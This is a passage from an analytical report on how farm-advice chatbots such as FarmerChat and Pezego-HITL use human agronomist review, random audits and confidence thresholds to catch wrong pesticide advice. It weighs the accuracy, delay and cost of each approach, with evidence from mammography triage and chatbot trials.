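Two reviewers read the same fluent text and may share the same gaps in knowledge, so adding a second one will help less than it would if their mistakes were independent. Becker and colleagues describe mixed results for double reading. Double reading doubles the work and produces more false objections, so it makes sense mainly for pesticide doses, animal drugs and other dangerous subjects. The second reviewer shouldn't see the first one's verdict.

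### Whether review makes a flawed tool acceptable

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, argues that human oversight can do harm even when the overseers try their best. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found that they depend on oversight that people perform badly, according to the evidence. The promise of a human check makes officials and the public comfortable with tools they would otherwise reject. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person who approved the output, although more senior people decided to use the tool. Before institutions adopt an algorithm, Green wants them to show that it suits the task and that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit that evidence to public review.

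A ministry might hesitate to let a chatbot recommend pesticide doses, but agree once it hears that agronomists check the doubtful answers. If the agronomists catch a third of the wrong doses, the other two thirds still reach farmers, through a chatbot the ministry approved because of the check.

Review sometimes works very well. According to *For the record*, human review cut clinically significant errors in medical notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a misheard word often looks odd on the page, which makes it easier to spot than a wrong dose. Penda's experience suggests that an organisation can improve how its staff respond to flags if it measures and coaches them. Farmers without the service also have few better places to ask.

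That last point is a reason to offer farmers something, but not necessarily doses. Green doesn't propose removing the reviewers, so evidence that they sometimes help doesn't refute him. Danielle Bitterman, who studied AI replies to patients, takes a similar view in Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems*. She calls a human in the loop essential but not sufficient, and warns that doctors could miss more errors as they come to rely on the models.

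Green's demand is reasonable, and a farm service can meet it fairly easily. Before it opens to farmers, the service can put answers with wrong doses in a trial queue and publish the share that its agronomists correct. If that share is too low, the service can still answer questions about planting dates and prices, and refer farmers who ask for a dose to a staffed helpline.

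## Reusing corrections and checking the answers nobody reviewed

If the service stores an agronomist's correction of a wrong dose, it can help many more farmers than the one who asked, but any mistake the agronomist overlooked will reach them too. The service also has to check the answers that no agronomist saw separately, because stored corrections don't show whether those answers are right.

### Two ways to reuse a correction

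Suppose a draft answer on armyworm recommends a product that no longer works in the district, and the agronomist substitutes another. The service can add the correction to the knowledge base as a short entry giving the product, dose, crop, growth stage and district. The search can then find the entry for any related question, and the model writes a new answer from it. The service can instead store the whole corrected answer and resend it word for word when another farmer asks a matching question.

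A knowledge base entry can improve answers to many different questions, as probably happened during CataractBot's 24 weeks. But the search may miss the entry, and the model may still get the dose wrong even if it finds it. A stored answer contains exactly what the agronomist approved and costs almost nothing to send, but it may be wrong for a second farmer whose problem only looks like the first one's.

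A new entry also doesn't affect answers that the model writes from other sources. In *Ask, and they receive*, Rajaram quotes Digital Green's head of products, who says FarmerChat can go beyond its curated content, for example to recommend another pesticide when a farmer has already tried one and wants an alternative. A service that allows this should check every finished draft against the pesticide register, wherever the advice came from.

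### Approval, contradictions and expiry

Somebody has to decide which corrections become permanent. For the early FarmerChat, India's agriculture ministry validated every document in the knowledge base, according to OpenAI's *Digital Green*. A ministry can approve manuals, but it could hardly approve dozens of corrections a day, so a senior agronomist could do that instead. If a second review takes six minutes and 30 farmers later receive the answer, the review adds 12 seconds of work per farmer.

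Digital Green's procedure for preparing training data is a useful model. Two reviewers independently score 20% of the answers, and a senior agronomist steps in when their scores differ by more than one point out of five on any measure, such as accuracy or safety. Singh and colleagues report more than 90% agreement on doses and application rates, but less on choices such as organic or chemical treatment. When both options are sound, the reviewers record both.

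If a service adds a correction without removing the old advice, the search may return either version, depending on how the farmer words the question. Official documents can also contradict each other from the start, as they did in ASHABot. Other differences are legitimate, since Bihar and western Kenya have different rice pests and approved products. Each entry therefore needs to be labelled with the place it applies to.

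Singh and colleagues use a language model to find conflicts. It first merges statements that mean the same thing, which shrinks the collection by about 15%. It then looks for conflicting doses, timings or instructions, and serious conflicts go back to an expert. The team's similar test for finished answers counts 5 ml and 0.5 ml of the insecticide imidacloprid per litre as a contradiction, but not two different ways of removing the same pest. The team warns that such a test can miss subtler conflicts.

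Even correct entries go out of date. The time limits in this table are suggestions.

| Stored advice | What makes it outdated | Check again after |
|---|---|---|
| Maize price | The next market day | One day |
| Planting date | A new season or late rains | One season |
| Pesticide and dose | A ban, a new label or resistance in the pest | One year, and whenever the register changes |
| Crop variety | Loss of disease resistance, or a better variety | Two years |
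| Signs of nitrogen shortage | Very little | Five years |

Suppose a third of the pesticide entries go out of date each year, at an even pace. If the service checks them once a year, about one in six is outdated on average. With monthly checks, the share falls to about one in 70.

On the day a product is banned, a program should search all the stored answers for its active ingredient and withdraw every match, rather than wait for the next check. *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024) describes how FarmerChat's knowledge base for Kenyan dairy farmers included a table of banned products. But a stored answer bypasses the knowledge base, so adding a product to such a table doesn't stop the service from sending an old answer that recommends it. The service should also record which sources each answer used and which farmers received it, so that it can warn those farmers.

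### Pezego-HITL in Ghana

Li and colleagues built the most complete farm example of this kind of reuse, Pezego-HITL, and published their results in July 2026. A farmer reports a pest through an app, and the report goes through these steps:

1. The system looks for a stored answer with the same crop, pest and growth stage. If any of the three differs, the similarity score is zero.
2. If all three match, the score is 0.6 times the closeness of the two places plus 0.4 times the similarity of the two descriptions of the damage. With a score of at least 0.83, the farmer gets the stored answer in under a second.
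3. Otherwise, a language model drafts an answer using the pesticide register, and an automatic check against the register makes it rewrite any draft that breaks a rule.
4. An extension officer from the farmer's area approves or edits the draft.
5. The approved answer joins the store. The developers also study repeated edits to improve the prompts and the search, and to find gaps in the database.

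Place matters most in the score. If two reports come from the same place and closeness counts as 1, their descriptions need a similarity of only (0.83 − 0.6)/0.4, or about 0.58. If closeness is 0.8, they need 0.88. If closeness is below about 0.72, even identical descriptions don't qualify. Favouring place makes sense because pests vary by district, but two neighbours can get the same answer after describing rather different damage. The score also ignores the date and has no separate term for what the farmer has already sprayed. If the app misidentifies the pest, the system will look for a match to the wrong one.

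The simulation mentioned earlier used 1,240 pest reports from two regions and two cropping seasons. The system reused a stored answer for 739 reports (59.6%) and drafted new answers for the other 501. The table shows the share of answers that met every pesticide rule and the time within which 95% of answers were ready, for a small commercial model and an open model that a service could run on its own computers.

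| System | gpt-5.4-nano | Open model based on Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 62%, 8.4 seconds | 44%, 6.2 seconds |
| With database and automatic criticism | 89%, 28.6 seconds | 79%, 22.4 seconds |
| With stored answers as well | 94%, 12.9 seconds | 86%, 10.2 seconds |

If 89% of the 501 new drafts were compliant, the same rate as for drafts without the store, then about 97% of the 739 reused answers must have been compliant for the overall rate to reach 94%. About 20 reused answers would then have broken a rule. These matter more than 20 bad new drafts because the system can keep sending them.

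Reuse also depends on how repetitive the reports are. Real farmers may describe their problems less uniformly than simulated farmers do, in which case fewer reports would match. Lowering the 0.83 threshold increased reuse but reduced compliance, though compliance was stable between 0.80 and 0.85.

The times cover only the computer's work. An officer still has to review each new draft, and before the app, 70% of the officers surveyed took 2 to 24 hours to give a recommendation. A farmer with an unusual pest gains little from the stored answers and may wait hours for the officer. According to the team's description of the routing, reused answers reach farmers quickly because they go out without a new review. Another passage mentions officers seeing stored templates, so the practice may vary. If reused answers skip review, an officer would need to read only 40% of the answers, but nobody would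 check whether each stored answer fits the new farmer's field.

### How reliable the Ghana results are

The language model that judged the simulated answers, gpt-5.5-pro, had been tested on 135 real reports that officers reviewed during training workshops. It flagged 16 of the 19 drafts that the officers had changed in substance and wrongly flagged two of the other 116.

The published accuracy doesn't follow from those counts. Three misses and two false alarms leave 130 correct judgements out of 135, which is 96.3%, but the team reports 91.9%. It also reports a kappa of 0.77. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

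κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The officers changed 19 of the 135 drafts and the judge objected to 18, so they would agree 76.3% of the time by chance. Kappa is then (0.963 − 0.763)/(1 − 0.763), or 0.84. The two published figures are also inconsistent with each other, because with 19 changed drafts and 91.9% accuracy, kappa can be at most 0.73. The counts may be wrong, or the team may have calculated the summary figures from other data.

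The discrepancy probably doesn't affect the main comparison. If the judge made errors at the rates implied by the counts, the true share of answers that broke a rule would be about 5% for the full system and 44% for the model alone, instead of 6% and 38%. A bigger problem is that the test had only 19 changed drafts, so the judge's true detection rate could be between about 60% and 97%. The test also measured the judge's agreement with the officers' edits, whereas its task in the simulation was to check compliance with pesticide rules.

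The officers left 102 of the 135 drafts untouched and changed 14 without altering the advice. They altered the advice in the other 19, some of which needed several kinds of change. Sixteen involved the choice of pesticide or the dose, nine involved safety, and nine involved field inspection or methods such as weeding.

In the 19 drafts, the officers changed an average of 38% of the words. Many edits added something useful, such as a local brand name or the amount for one knapsack sprayer, without correcting an error. The 14% rate of substantive change is not an error rate, because it includes drafts that were correct but incomplete and leaves out any mistakes the officers missed.

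Li and colleagues also surveyed 30 officers and 36 farmers. The officers supported an average of 1,481 farmers each, though the number varied widely. Twenty-five officers agreed that being able to edit the drafts was important, and 14 had noticed the AI making mistakes. The team asked only whether officers had noticed any mistakes, yet it describes the result as mistakes in nearly half of the cases.

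Of the 36 farmers, 34 agreed that an officer's check made them trust the advice more. Li and colleagues conclude that purely automatic advice lacks credibility. But 33 of the farmers also said they trusted the app's recommendations, and the survey had no comparison group that received unchecked advice. Most of the farmers also believed the app had saved much of their crop, though nobody measured the harvests.

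In the survey, 24 of the 36 farmers had bought sprays from a local shop without advice before using the app. The app may well be better than that, even if the true compliance rate is below 94%. If farmers trust an answer because an officer checked it, the app should tell them when that officer was checking another farmer's report.

### What the review log leaves out

The stored corrections and the record of reviews come only from answers that somebody checked. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions a day, reviewers read 150 flagged drafts, 60 of them wrong. The other 850 answers go straight to farmers, and 37 of those are wrong.

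Suppose a new maize disease arrives, and the accuracy of the model's most confident answers falls from 98% to 90%. The number of unreviewed wrong answers then rises from 37 to 85 a day. If the confidence scores stay the same, the service flags the same drafts, and nothing in the review log changes.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. An earlier decision determines which outcomes people can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have come back for trial. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) links the problem to verification bias in medicine, where estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong because only selected patients get the definitive examination.

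The flagged drafts aren't representative of the rest. In the example, 40% of the flagged drafts are wrong, compared with 4.4% of the others. A calibration curve based only on flagged drafts would have no data above the threshold. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a program trained on such data has to extrapolate to the cases nobody checked, and may get them wrong.

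Good results logged just below the threshold also give the service a reason to lower it, but the log gives no direct reason to raise it, because it never shows that answers above the threshold have become worse. The KTH algorithm's pessimistic estimates don't solve this, because they don't reveal later changes in answers the algorithm has stopped flagging.

### What a random audit adds

A random audit of the unflagged answers fills this gap. For this to work, every kind of case must have some chance of getting a label, a condition known as overlap and stated in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023). Drawing cases at random also avoids unrecorded influences that may affect people's choices, such as a farmer's reputation for complaining. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that such influences can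 leave only a range of possible results.

An unflagged farm answer stays in the log, so an agronomist can still grade it a week later. This makes farm advice easier to check than bail decisions, because a court can't go back and release a defendant it detained to see what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) relies on experts' guesses about cardiac arrest patients whose chance of recovery nobody could observe.

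The margin of error for a sample of *n* answers, at the usual 95% confidence, is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the error rate. If 4% of the unflagged answers are wrong, the audit looks like this:

| Answers audited | Wrong answers expected | Margin of error | Work at six minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 4 points | 10 hours |
| 400 | 16 | 2 points | 40 hours |
| 1,600 | 64 | 1 point | 160 hours |

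A sample of 400 answers therefore places the error rate between roughly 2% and 6%. A sample that size is about as informative for a service that gets a million questions a month as for one that gets 100,000. Halving the margin means reviewing four times as many answers.

The formula assumes that the auditors find every mistake. If they catch 80%, a measured rate of 4% means 5% of the answers are wrong. If they catch only a third, as the doctors in Biro's experiment did, the true rate is 12%. The service should therefore plant known errors in the audit as well as in the review queue. Auditors, like reviewers, need the original recording.

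A language model can grade far more answers than experts can. Precision Development's *Evaluating AI for Learning* recommends using one and having experts score a subset of the answers to check its grades. In an audit, that subset should include plenty of answers that the model passed, because those may contain mistakes it can't detect.

### What Digital Green publishes about its reviews

Loukides (2024) reported in *Generative AI for Farming* that Digital Green manually reviewed 15% of FarmerChat's usage logs and constantly tested the app with golden questions. He didn't say how reviewers chose the 15%. If they chose at random, that would be far more than an audit needs. The total at the time was roughly 300,000 queries, so 15% would be about 45,000 answers.

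Digital Green doesn't appear to have published the current share of answers that are reviewed. Singh and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent description, reporting more than 25,000 reviewed question-and-answer pairs and over 1.5 million queries. That would be less than 2%, but the counts may cover different periods, and staff may review other logs separately.

How reviewers choose answers matters more than what share they review. According to Singh and colleagues, reviewers give priority to questions that are common, unfamiliar, ambiguous or previously flagged, and to those where the model has low confidence. This is a sensible way to find answers worth improving, partly because the most common fifth of question types accounts for 70% of the volume. But confident answers to uncommon questions are unlikely to be selected, so the results can't show the error rate for the whole service.

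Later accounts add little. The Better India gives no figures for the agronomists' checks. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* mentions continuing internal monitoring and describes tests with the International Food Policy Research Institute that include an agronomic review of the answers. The partners had not published the results at the time. Digital Green may well run a random audit internally, but outsiders can't tell.

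### A monthly routine

A service that audits one in 50 of its 850 unflagged answers a day grades 17 a day and reaches 400 in about three and a half weeks. It can then do the following each month:

1. **Regrade.** Experts grade the sample without seeing the confidence scores, and a second expert grades a fifth of it. Stored answers that the system reused belong in the sample too, next to the new farmer's question.
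2. **Recalibrate.** The service combines the audit with the review log to update its confidence scores. Each audited answer counts 50 times.
3. **Move the threshold.** If answers in some band are now right less often than the cost rule requires, the service flags that band.
4. **Look for drift.** The service compares error rates by crop, language and season with those of earlier months.

Suppose the audit includes 118 answers from the band that used to be right 90% of the time, and 35 of them are wrong. The band's new score is 70%, with a margin of error of about 8 points. On this estimate, the band falls below the threshold of 0.75, so reviewers should now see all 250 of its drafts each day. Flagged drafts would rise from 150 to 400 a day, or 40 an hour, twice as many as two reviewers can handle.

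The service should therefore look for a common cause before it changes the threshold for the whole band. If most of the 35 errors involve one outdated entry on maize, correcting that entry may be enough. Until then, the service can flag only the maize answers.

Drift is hard to see in small groups. If the 400 answers are divided evenly among five crops in two languages, each combination has 40. With a true error rate of 4% everywhere, there is still a 54% chance that at least one combination will have four or more wrong answers, an apparent error rate of 10% or higher. When that happens, the service should audit another 100 or 200 answers from that combination before concluding that its error rate has changed. Even for the whole service, a rise from 16 to 28 wrong answers in 400 is just within what chance could produce.

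Some warning signs appear sooner because they don't depend on grading. The service can count how many questions mention a pest that isn't in the knowledge base, how many drafts fall below the threshold, and how many Hindi transcripts have low recognition scores. It can't conclude from these counts that answers have become worse, but it can use them to decide where to audit next. It is better to compare July's counts with the previous July's than with May's, because farmers ask about different things once the rains start.

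Reviewers' standards can change too. Digital Green fills 10% of its review queue with answers that reviewers have already scored. If the same answers get lower marks than before, the reviewers have become stricter, and the chatbot may not have changed.

### Complaints and harvests

Farmers' reports are most useful for finding rare, dangerous answers. If one unflagged answer in 2,000 is dangerous, about three go out each week, but a sample of 400 has only an 18% chance of containing one. A farmer whose crop dies may call, and that call can reveal a stored answer that many others have received. The service should give every answer a number that the farmer can quote.

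An absence of complaints is weak evidence that the answers are right. 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) interviewed 450 users in Kenya. Ninety per cent reported no challenges with the app, and of those asked, 82% found its advice very trustworthy. Eight of the 450 mentioned inaccurate information, but this 2% doesn't measure how often the answers were wrong, because a farmer who needs to ask for the right dose is unlikely to recognise a wrong one.

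The study also looked at what farmers did with the advice, which is harder to learn from a log. Interviewers reminded farmers of their recent questions, without showing them the app's answers, and asked what they had done. Analysts then compared the farmers' actions with the answers. About half of the 450 farmers reported actions that at least partly matched the advice. In one mismatch, the app had recommended raising black soldier flies, but the farmer bought pesticides.

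The harvest is therefore a poor measure of whether an answer was right. The farmer may not have followed the advice, or the rains may have failed after a good recommendation. A good harvest can also follow wrong advice, for example when a farmer sprays for a pest that would have done little damage anyway.

Precision Development considers it essential to run a randomized trial or another rigorous study of results on farms before a service expands. A trial can show whether farmers with the service do better than those without it, but not which answers were bad. It also takes at least a season, and by then the model and some of the pesticide advice may have changed.

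## Speed, accuracy and cost of the whole pipeline

The remaining error, the share of all answers still wrong when they reach the user, depends on the model, the confidence score and the reviewers together. It has three parts: wrong answers that get no flag, flagged wrong answers that reviewers miss, and right answers that reviewers spoil. As a formula,

remaining error = *u* + (1 − *s*) × *f* + *h* × *g*

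Here *u* is the share of all answers that are wrong and unflagged, *f* is the share that are wrong and flagged, and *g* is the share that are right and flagged. The catch rate is *s*, and *h* is the share of right drafts that reviewers spoil.

In the four-band example with 1,000 questions a day, flagging the two lowest bands gives reviewers 150 drafts, 60 of them wrong, and leaves 37 wrong answers among the other 850. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors and don't spoil any correct drafts, the remaining error rate is 0.037 + 0.2 × 0.060, or 4.9%. Even perfect reviewers couldn't get the rate below 3.7%, because they never see those 37 answers.

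### Four policies compared

The table shows the total cost of four policies, where one unit is the cost of one review. The total is the number of reviews plus the cost of the wrong answers that remain. Flagging 150 drafts leaves 49 wrong answers, so if each costs five times as much as a review, the total is 150 + 5 × 49 = 395 units. The last two columns use the earlier queueing assumptions (six minutes a review, a ten-hour day) and the smallest team that can keep up. The wait includes the review itself.

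| Policy | Wrong answers left | Total if a wrong answer costs 5 | Total if it costs 25 | Reviewers | Average wait for a reviewed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything | 97 | 485 | 2,425 | 0 | None |
| Flag 150 | 49 | 395 | 1,375 | 2 | 14 minutes |
| Flag 400 | 29 | 545 | 1,125 | 5 | 9 minutes |
| Review all 1,000 | 19 | 1,097 | 1,485 | 11 | 10 minutes |

The first 150 reviews remove 48 errors, or about one for every three reviews. The next 250 remove one for every 12 or 13, and the last 600 remove one for every 62. If a wrong answer costs as much as 5 reviews, only the first 150 reviews are worthwhile. If it costs as much as 25, the next 250 are too. Checking every draft is worthwhile only if a wrong answer costs more than 62 reviews.

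The waits are similar because each team is just large enough for its work. The number of farmers who wait varies much more, from 150 to 1,000 a day.

These totals also leave out idle time. Two reviewers could finish 200 drafts a day, and the service pays them for the whole day even if it flags only 150. With idle time included, flagging 150 costs 445 units when a wrong answer costs 5, only 40 less than sending everything. The cheapest policy is still the same at both prices of a wrong answer.

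### When the ranking changes

Each pair of rows below changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Change | Cost of a wrong answer | Send everything | Flag 150 | Flag 400 | Review all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score ranks answers no better than chance | 5 | 485 | 577 | 730 | 1,097 |
| The score ranks answers no better than chance | 25 | 2,425 | 2,284 | 2,049 | 1,485 |
| Reviewers catch half of the errors | 5 | 485 | 485 | 673 | 1,243 |
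| Reviewers catch half of the errors | 25 | 2,425 | 1,825 | 1,763 | 2,213 |
| Reviewers spoil 5% of right drafts | 5 | 485 | 418 | 624 | 1,323 |
| Reviewers spoil 5% of right drafts | 25 | 2,425 | 1,488 | 1,519 | 2,614 |
| Each wait costs the farmer as much as a review | 5 | 485 | 545 | 945 | 2,097 |
| Each wait costs the farmer as much as a review | 25 | 2,425 | 1,525 | 1,525 | 2,485 |

If the score is useless, the cheapest policy is to review either every draft or none, depending on whether checking a randomly chosen draft is worthwhile. A service can test its score without knowing the catch rate by counting how many reviews fix a real error. If a wrong answer costs five times as much as a review, at least one review in five must fix an error, or the reviews cost more than they save. If it costs 25 times as much, one in 25 is enough.

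When reviewers catch only half of the errors and a wrong answer costs 5, flagging 150 drafts saves nothing. Flagging only the 50 most doubtful would be better, bringing the total cost to 460. If reviewers catch a third of the errors, as the doctors in Biro's experiment did, flagging 150 drafts costs less in total than flagging 400, even when a wrong answer costs 25 (2,075 against 2,117).

Delay matters most for urgent questions. The goat with a bloated belly in the queueing example is worth $60, and each hour of waiting carries a 25% risk of losing it. A 14-minute wait therefore costs about $3.50. If a review costs $1 and a wrong answer loses the goat, the service should review any draft with less than a 91% chance of being right. A 160-minute wait, like that of CataractBot's patients, costs about $40 and lowers the threshold to 15%. The service should then send almost any draft without review,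 or tell the farmer to ring a vet.

### Other uses for the money

A stronger model could prevent errors that reviewers would otherwise have to find. If a new model halved the errors in every band and a wrong answer cost 5 units, sending every draft without review would cost about 243 units, far less than using the old model and flagging 150 of its drafts. Only the new model's 50 most doubtful drafts would still be worth reviewing. If the new model cost a hundredth of a review more per answer, it would add 10 units a day, and preventing three errors would more than cover that.

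A larger or more expensive model isn't necessarily better at farm advice. On Singh and colleagues' combined measure of completeness and accuracy, a fine-tuned GPT-4o Mini scored 51.8% and GPT-4 scored 37.3%, although GPT-4 cost more than six times as much to run. Two much larger models without farm training scored below 24%, perhaps partly because the prompts didn't suit them. All these models are now old. The measure also includes completeness, so the higher score doesn't show that the fine-tuned model made fewer mistakes. Digital Green fine-tunes small models such as GPT-4o Mini to reduce infrastructure costs, according to its *Cultivating the Future* (2026).

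The money could also go into better knowledge. The fine-tuned GPT-4o Mini was trained on about 12,000 expert-checked examples. When Singh and colleagues used 62,000 examples that included synthetic ones, it scored 33.0%, below the 37.2% it scored without fine-tuning. With 130,000, it scored 52.7%. Agronomists may therefore do more good by improving the knowledge base than by reviewing answers. If one outdated entry causes five wrong answers a day, an agronomist could prevent them all by spending an hour replacing it, the time needed for ten reviews.

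A second model can review every draft first and pass on only those it objects to for human review. A judge as accurate as the one in the Ghana trial would pass on about 97 of the 1,000 drafts in the example, 82 of them wrong. After human review, about 32 errors would remain. The total cost would be about 255 units if a wrong answer costs 5 and about 890 if it costs 25, plus the price of the model calls. This would be cheaper than all four policies. But the Ghana test was too small to rule out a detection rate of only 60%. At that rate, the total would be about 1,335 units if a wrong answer costs 25, more than for flagging 400 drafts by score.

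An ordinary program may be enough to check doses. Reza and colleagues inserted 118 dosage errors into 38 verified answers, and their checker caught 114 of them without rejecting any of the 38 originals. They haven't measured the checker's effect on officers' workload or farmers' harvests.

Asking the farmer a question takes no reviewer time. If a missing fact, such as the crop, caused 20 of the 97 wrong answers in the example, asking for it could prevent all 20. Reviewers would need more than 60 reviews to correct that many, at the rate they achieve with 150 flagged drafts.

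Finally, the service can decline to answer. If a draft has a 40% chance of being right, reviewing it costs an average of 1.6 units when a wrong answer costs 5, and 4 units when a wrong answer costs 25. These averages include the cost of errors that reviewers miss. Declining is cheaper if going without an answer costs the farmer less than the review. That is probably true for a question about mulch, but for an armyworm attack it depends on whom else the farmer can ask.

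### Evidence from breast screening

Two studies of mammograms are the best evidence that sorting cases by score can save labour without losing accuracy. Neither used a language model, and in both, researchers could check the results against later cancer diagnoses, a far clearer standard than farm advice has.

MASAI is a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every scan. For half of the women, an AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The AI also helped the radiologists detect cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that this arrangement cut the radiologists' reading work by 44% and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the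 normal routine.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 and 93 women, based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The new routine therefore met the trial's standard of being no more than 20% worse, but the trial didn't show that it prevents interval cancers. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with the AI and 73.8% without it, and the rate of false alarms was the same.

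This is strong evidence for sorting, but only for choosing between one reader and two. A radiologist still read every woman's scan, whereas nobody reads an unflagged farm answer. Some of the extra cancers may also have been found because the AI helped with detection, not because of the sorting. Even a good scoring system can miss many cases. In the comparison of AI versions, the newer version gave its top score to about 93% of the cancers found by screening but only 45% of the interval cancers. Some of the other interval cancers may not have been visible yet, but if only scans with the top score had gone to a second reader, more than half of the interval cancers would have had only one.

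CoDoC is closer to a farm service, because it leaves most cases to the AI alone. It uses past cases with a known diagnosis to estimate how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each confidence score, then passes new cases to clinicians in the score ranges where they do better (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*). The team tested it on scans of 25,856 British women from 2012 to 2015, 414 of whom turned out to have cancer. Compared with two readers and an arbiter, CoDoC found as many cancers with 66% less work for clinicians. The team reports 25% fewer false alarms, though its published rates (3.9% before and 3.1% after) imply closer to 20%.

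But this result was calculated from old records, in what Google DeepMind (2023) calls hypothetical medical settings. No patient's care depended on it, and the clinicians had made their decisions during routine work, not while reviewing a queue of doubtful cases. Dvijotham and colleagues also tried CoDoC with five commercial systems that look for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. It reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% with three of them. With the other two, no rule for handing over cases by score could have brought a significant improvement. A farm service could also find that handing over answers by score brings no significant improvement.

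### Trials with chatbots

No published trial appears to have compared flagged review with no review in an advisory chatbot, for farmers or anyone else. A few studies come near:

- *Conversational Medical AI* (2024) describes a randomized experiment with 926 cases in a medical chat service. Patients rated conversations with a doctor-supervised chatbot slightly higher than the usual ones (4.58 against 4.42 out of 5). No group used the chatbot without supervision.
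- Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, gave one group of hospital patients a chatbot alone and another the same chatbot with staff support. The results were equivalent, but the staff helped patients use the chatbot and did not serve as reviewers of its answers.
- The American health company Included Health reports that a new risk classifier sent 65% fewer standard-risk questions straight to its staff. That is a saving in labour, and the company's own figure.

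A randomized trial of FarmerChat in 600 Kenyan villages is due to end in March 2027. In *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, Abate (2025) plans to measure farmers' knowledge, practices, productivity and income. The trial compares villages with and without the app, and with and without a motivational video. It doesn't vary human review, so it may show whether the service helps farmers but not whether reviewers improve it.

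### Human experts alone

Services in which people answer every question are much slower. *A Cautious Embrace of LLMs* (Pitre, 2025) reports that experts on the US platform Ask an Expert, often from the user's own state, took hours or days to reply. The platform built up about 400,000 questions and answers over the years. *Digital Green* (Gandhi, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2009) notes that aAQUA, an online service in India, typically took 24 to 48 hours. With flagged review, 850 of the 1,000 farmers in the example get an answer within seconds. The other 150 may wait as long as Ask an Expert's users did if the reviewers have other jobs.

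### What the service costs per farmer

Supporters of FarmerChat often say that it cuts the cost of advice from $35 per farmer to less than $1. IndiaAI's *FarmerChat*, a page from the Indian government's AI programme, presents a cost below $1 as both an achievement and a goal, and doesn't name anyone who measured it. OpenAI describes $0.35 as an early estimate, and the Rockefeller Foundation describes it as the expected cost.

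The $35 seems to be the cost of getting one farmer to adopt a practice, rather than the cost of serving one farmer. Gandhi, Veeraraghavan and colleagues compared ordinary field extension with village video screenings in 16 Indian villages in 2007 and 2008. Field extension cost $840 a year for a village of 200 households, and 11% of households adopted a new practice, so each adoption cost $38.18. With video screenings, each adoption cost $3.70. The research network J-PAL and Digital Green itself both describe the later, rounded figures of $35 and $3.50 as costs per adoption. Comparing $35 with the cost of one chatbot user exaggerates the saving, because field extension in that study cost only $4.20 a year per household served.

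| Figures from | Field extension | Digital service | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi, Veeraraghavan and colleagues | $38.18 | $3.70 (videos) | One adoption of a practice |
| The same study | $4.20 | $3.15 (videos) | One household for a year |
| IndiaAI | $35 | Under $1 (FarmerChat) | One "farmer" |
| World Bank | About $5 | About $1.50 | One farmer for a year |

The last row, from the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*, is the fairest comparison, though the article doesn't say who measured the costs. The article predicts that combining AI with human advice will bring the cost below $1. Devex cites a similar average of $1.75 a year for 15 digital advisory services in 2021. So the saving is probably three- to fivefold, rather than 35-fold or 100-fold.

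Human review would reduce this cost advantage. Suppose a reviewer earns $3 an hour, so that a six-minute review costs $0.30, and each farmer asks ten questions a year. Flagging 15% of answers then adds $0.45 per farmer to the World Bank's figure of $1.50, and flagging 40% adds $1.20. Reviewing every answer adds $3, for a total of $4.50, about the price of field extension. The wage and the number of questions are guesses, but under these assumptions a service that reviews every answer could lose most of its cost advantage.

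### Safer answers or more farmers

The case for review rests on preventing rare, severe losses. At $0.30 a review, preventing one loss as large as Wu's $22,000 would pay for about 73,000 reviews, enough to check 150 drafts a day for 16 months. An average cost per wrong answer understates the harm, because farmers with little savings may never recover from losing a season's crop.

The argument against is that delay and cost also hurt farmers, though less visibly. Digital Green's *How We Work* argues that farmers without timely support lose crops. Digital Green is itself a provider of such support, and no one seems to have measured how much farmers lose by waiting for advice. More is known about where they turn in the meantime. In the villages that Gandhi, Veeraraghavan and colleagues studied, private dealers in seeds and fertiliser were the main source of advice. Some farmers distrusted the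 dealers' motives but found other sources harder to reach.

With a fixed budget, the two arguments can be compared directly. A budget of $1.5 million a year pays for a million farmers without review, or about 769,000 with 15% of answers flagged. In the example, a farmer who asks ten questions gets 9.03 right answers and 0.97 wrong ones without review, and 9.51 and 0.49 with it. Call the value of a right answer, compared with no advice, *b*, and the cost of a wrong one *w*. Serving more farmers without review then does more good if

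1,000,000 × (9.03*b* − 0.97*w*) > 769,000 × (9.51*b* − 0.49*w*)

which is true when *b* is more than about 0.35*w*. If a wrong answer costs a farmer $1.50 on average, a right one has to be worth more than about $0.50. For everyday questions about planting or prices, that seems plausible, and the access argument is then the stronger one. For pesticide doses, where *w* may be hundreds of times the price of a review, it fails. A service that reviews only dangerous subjects gives up far fewer farmers than one that flags 15% of everything.

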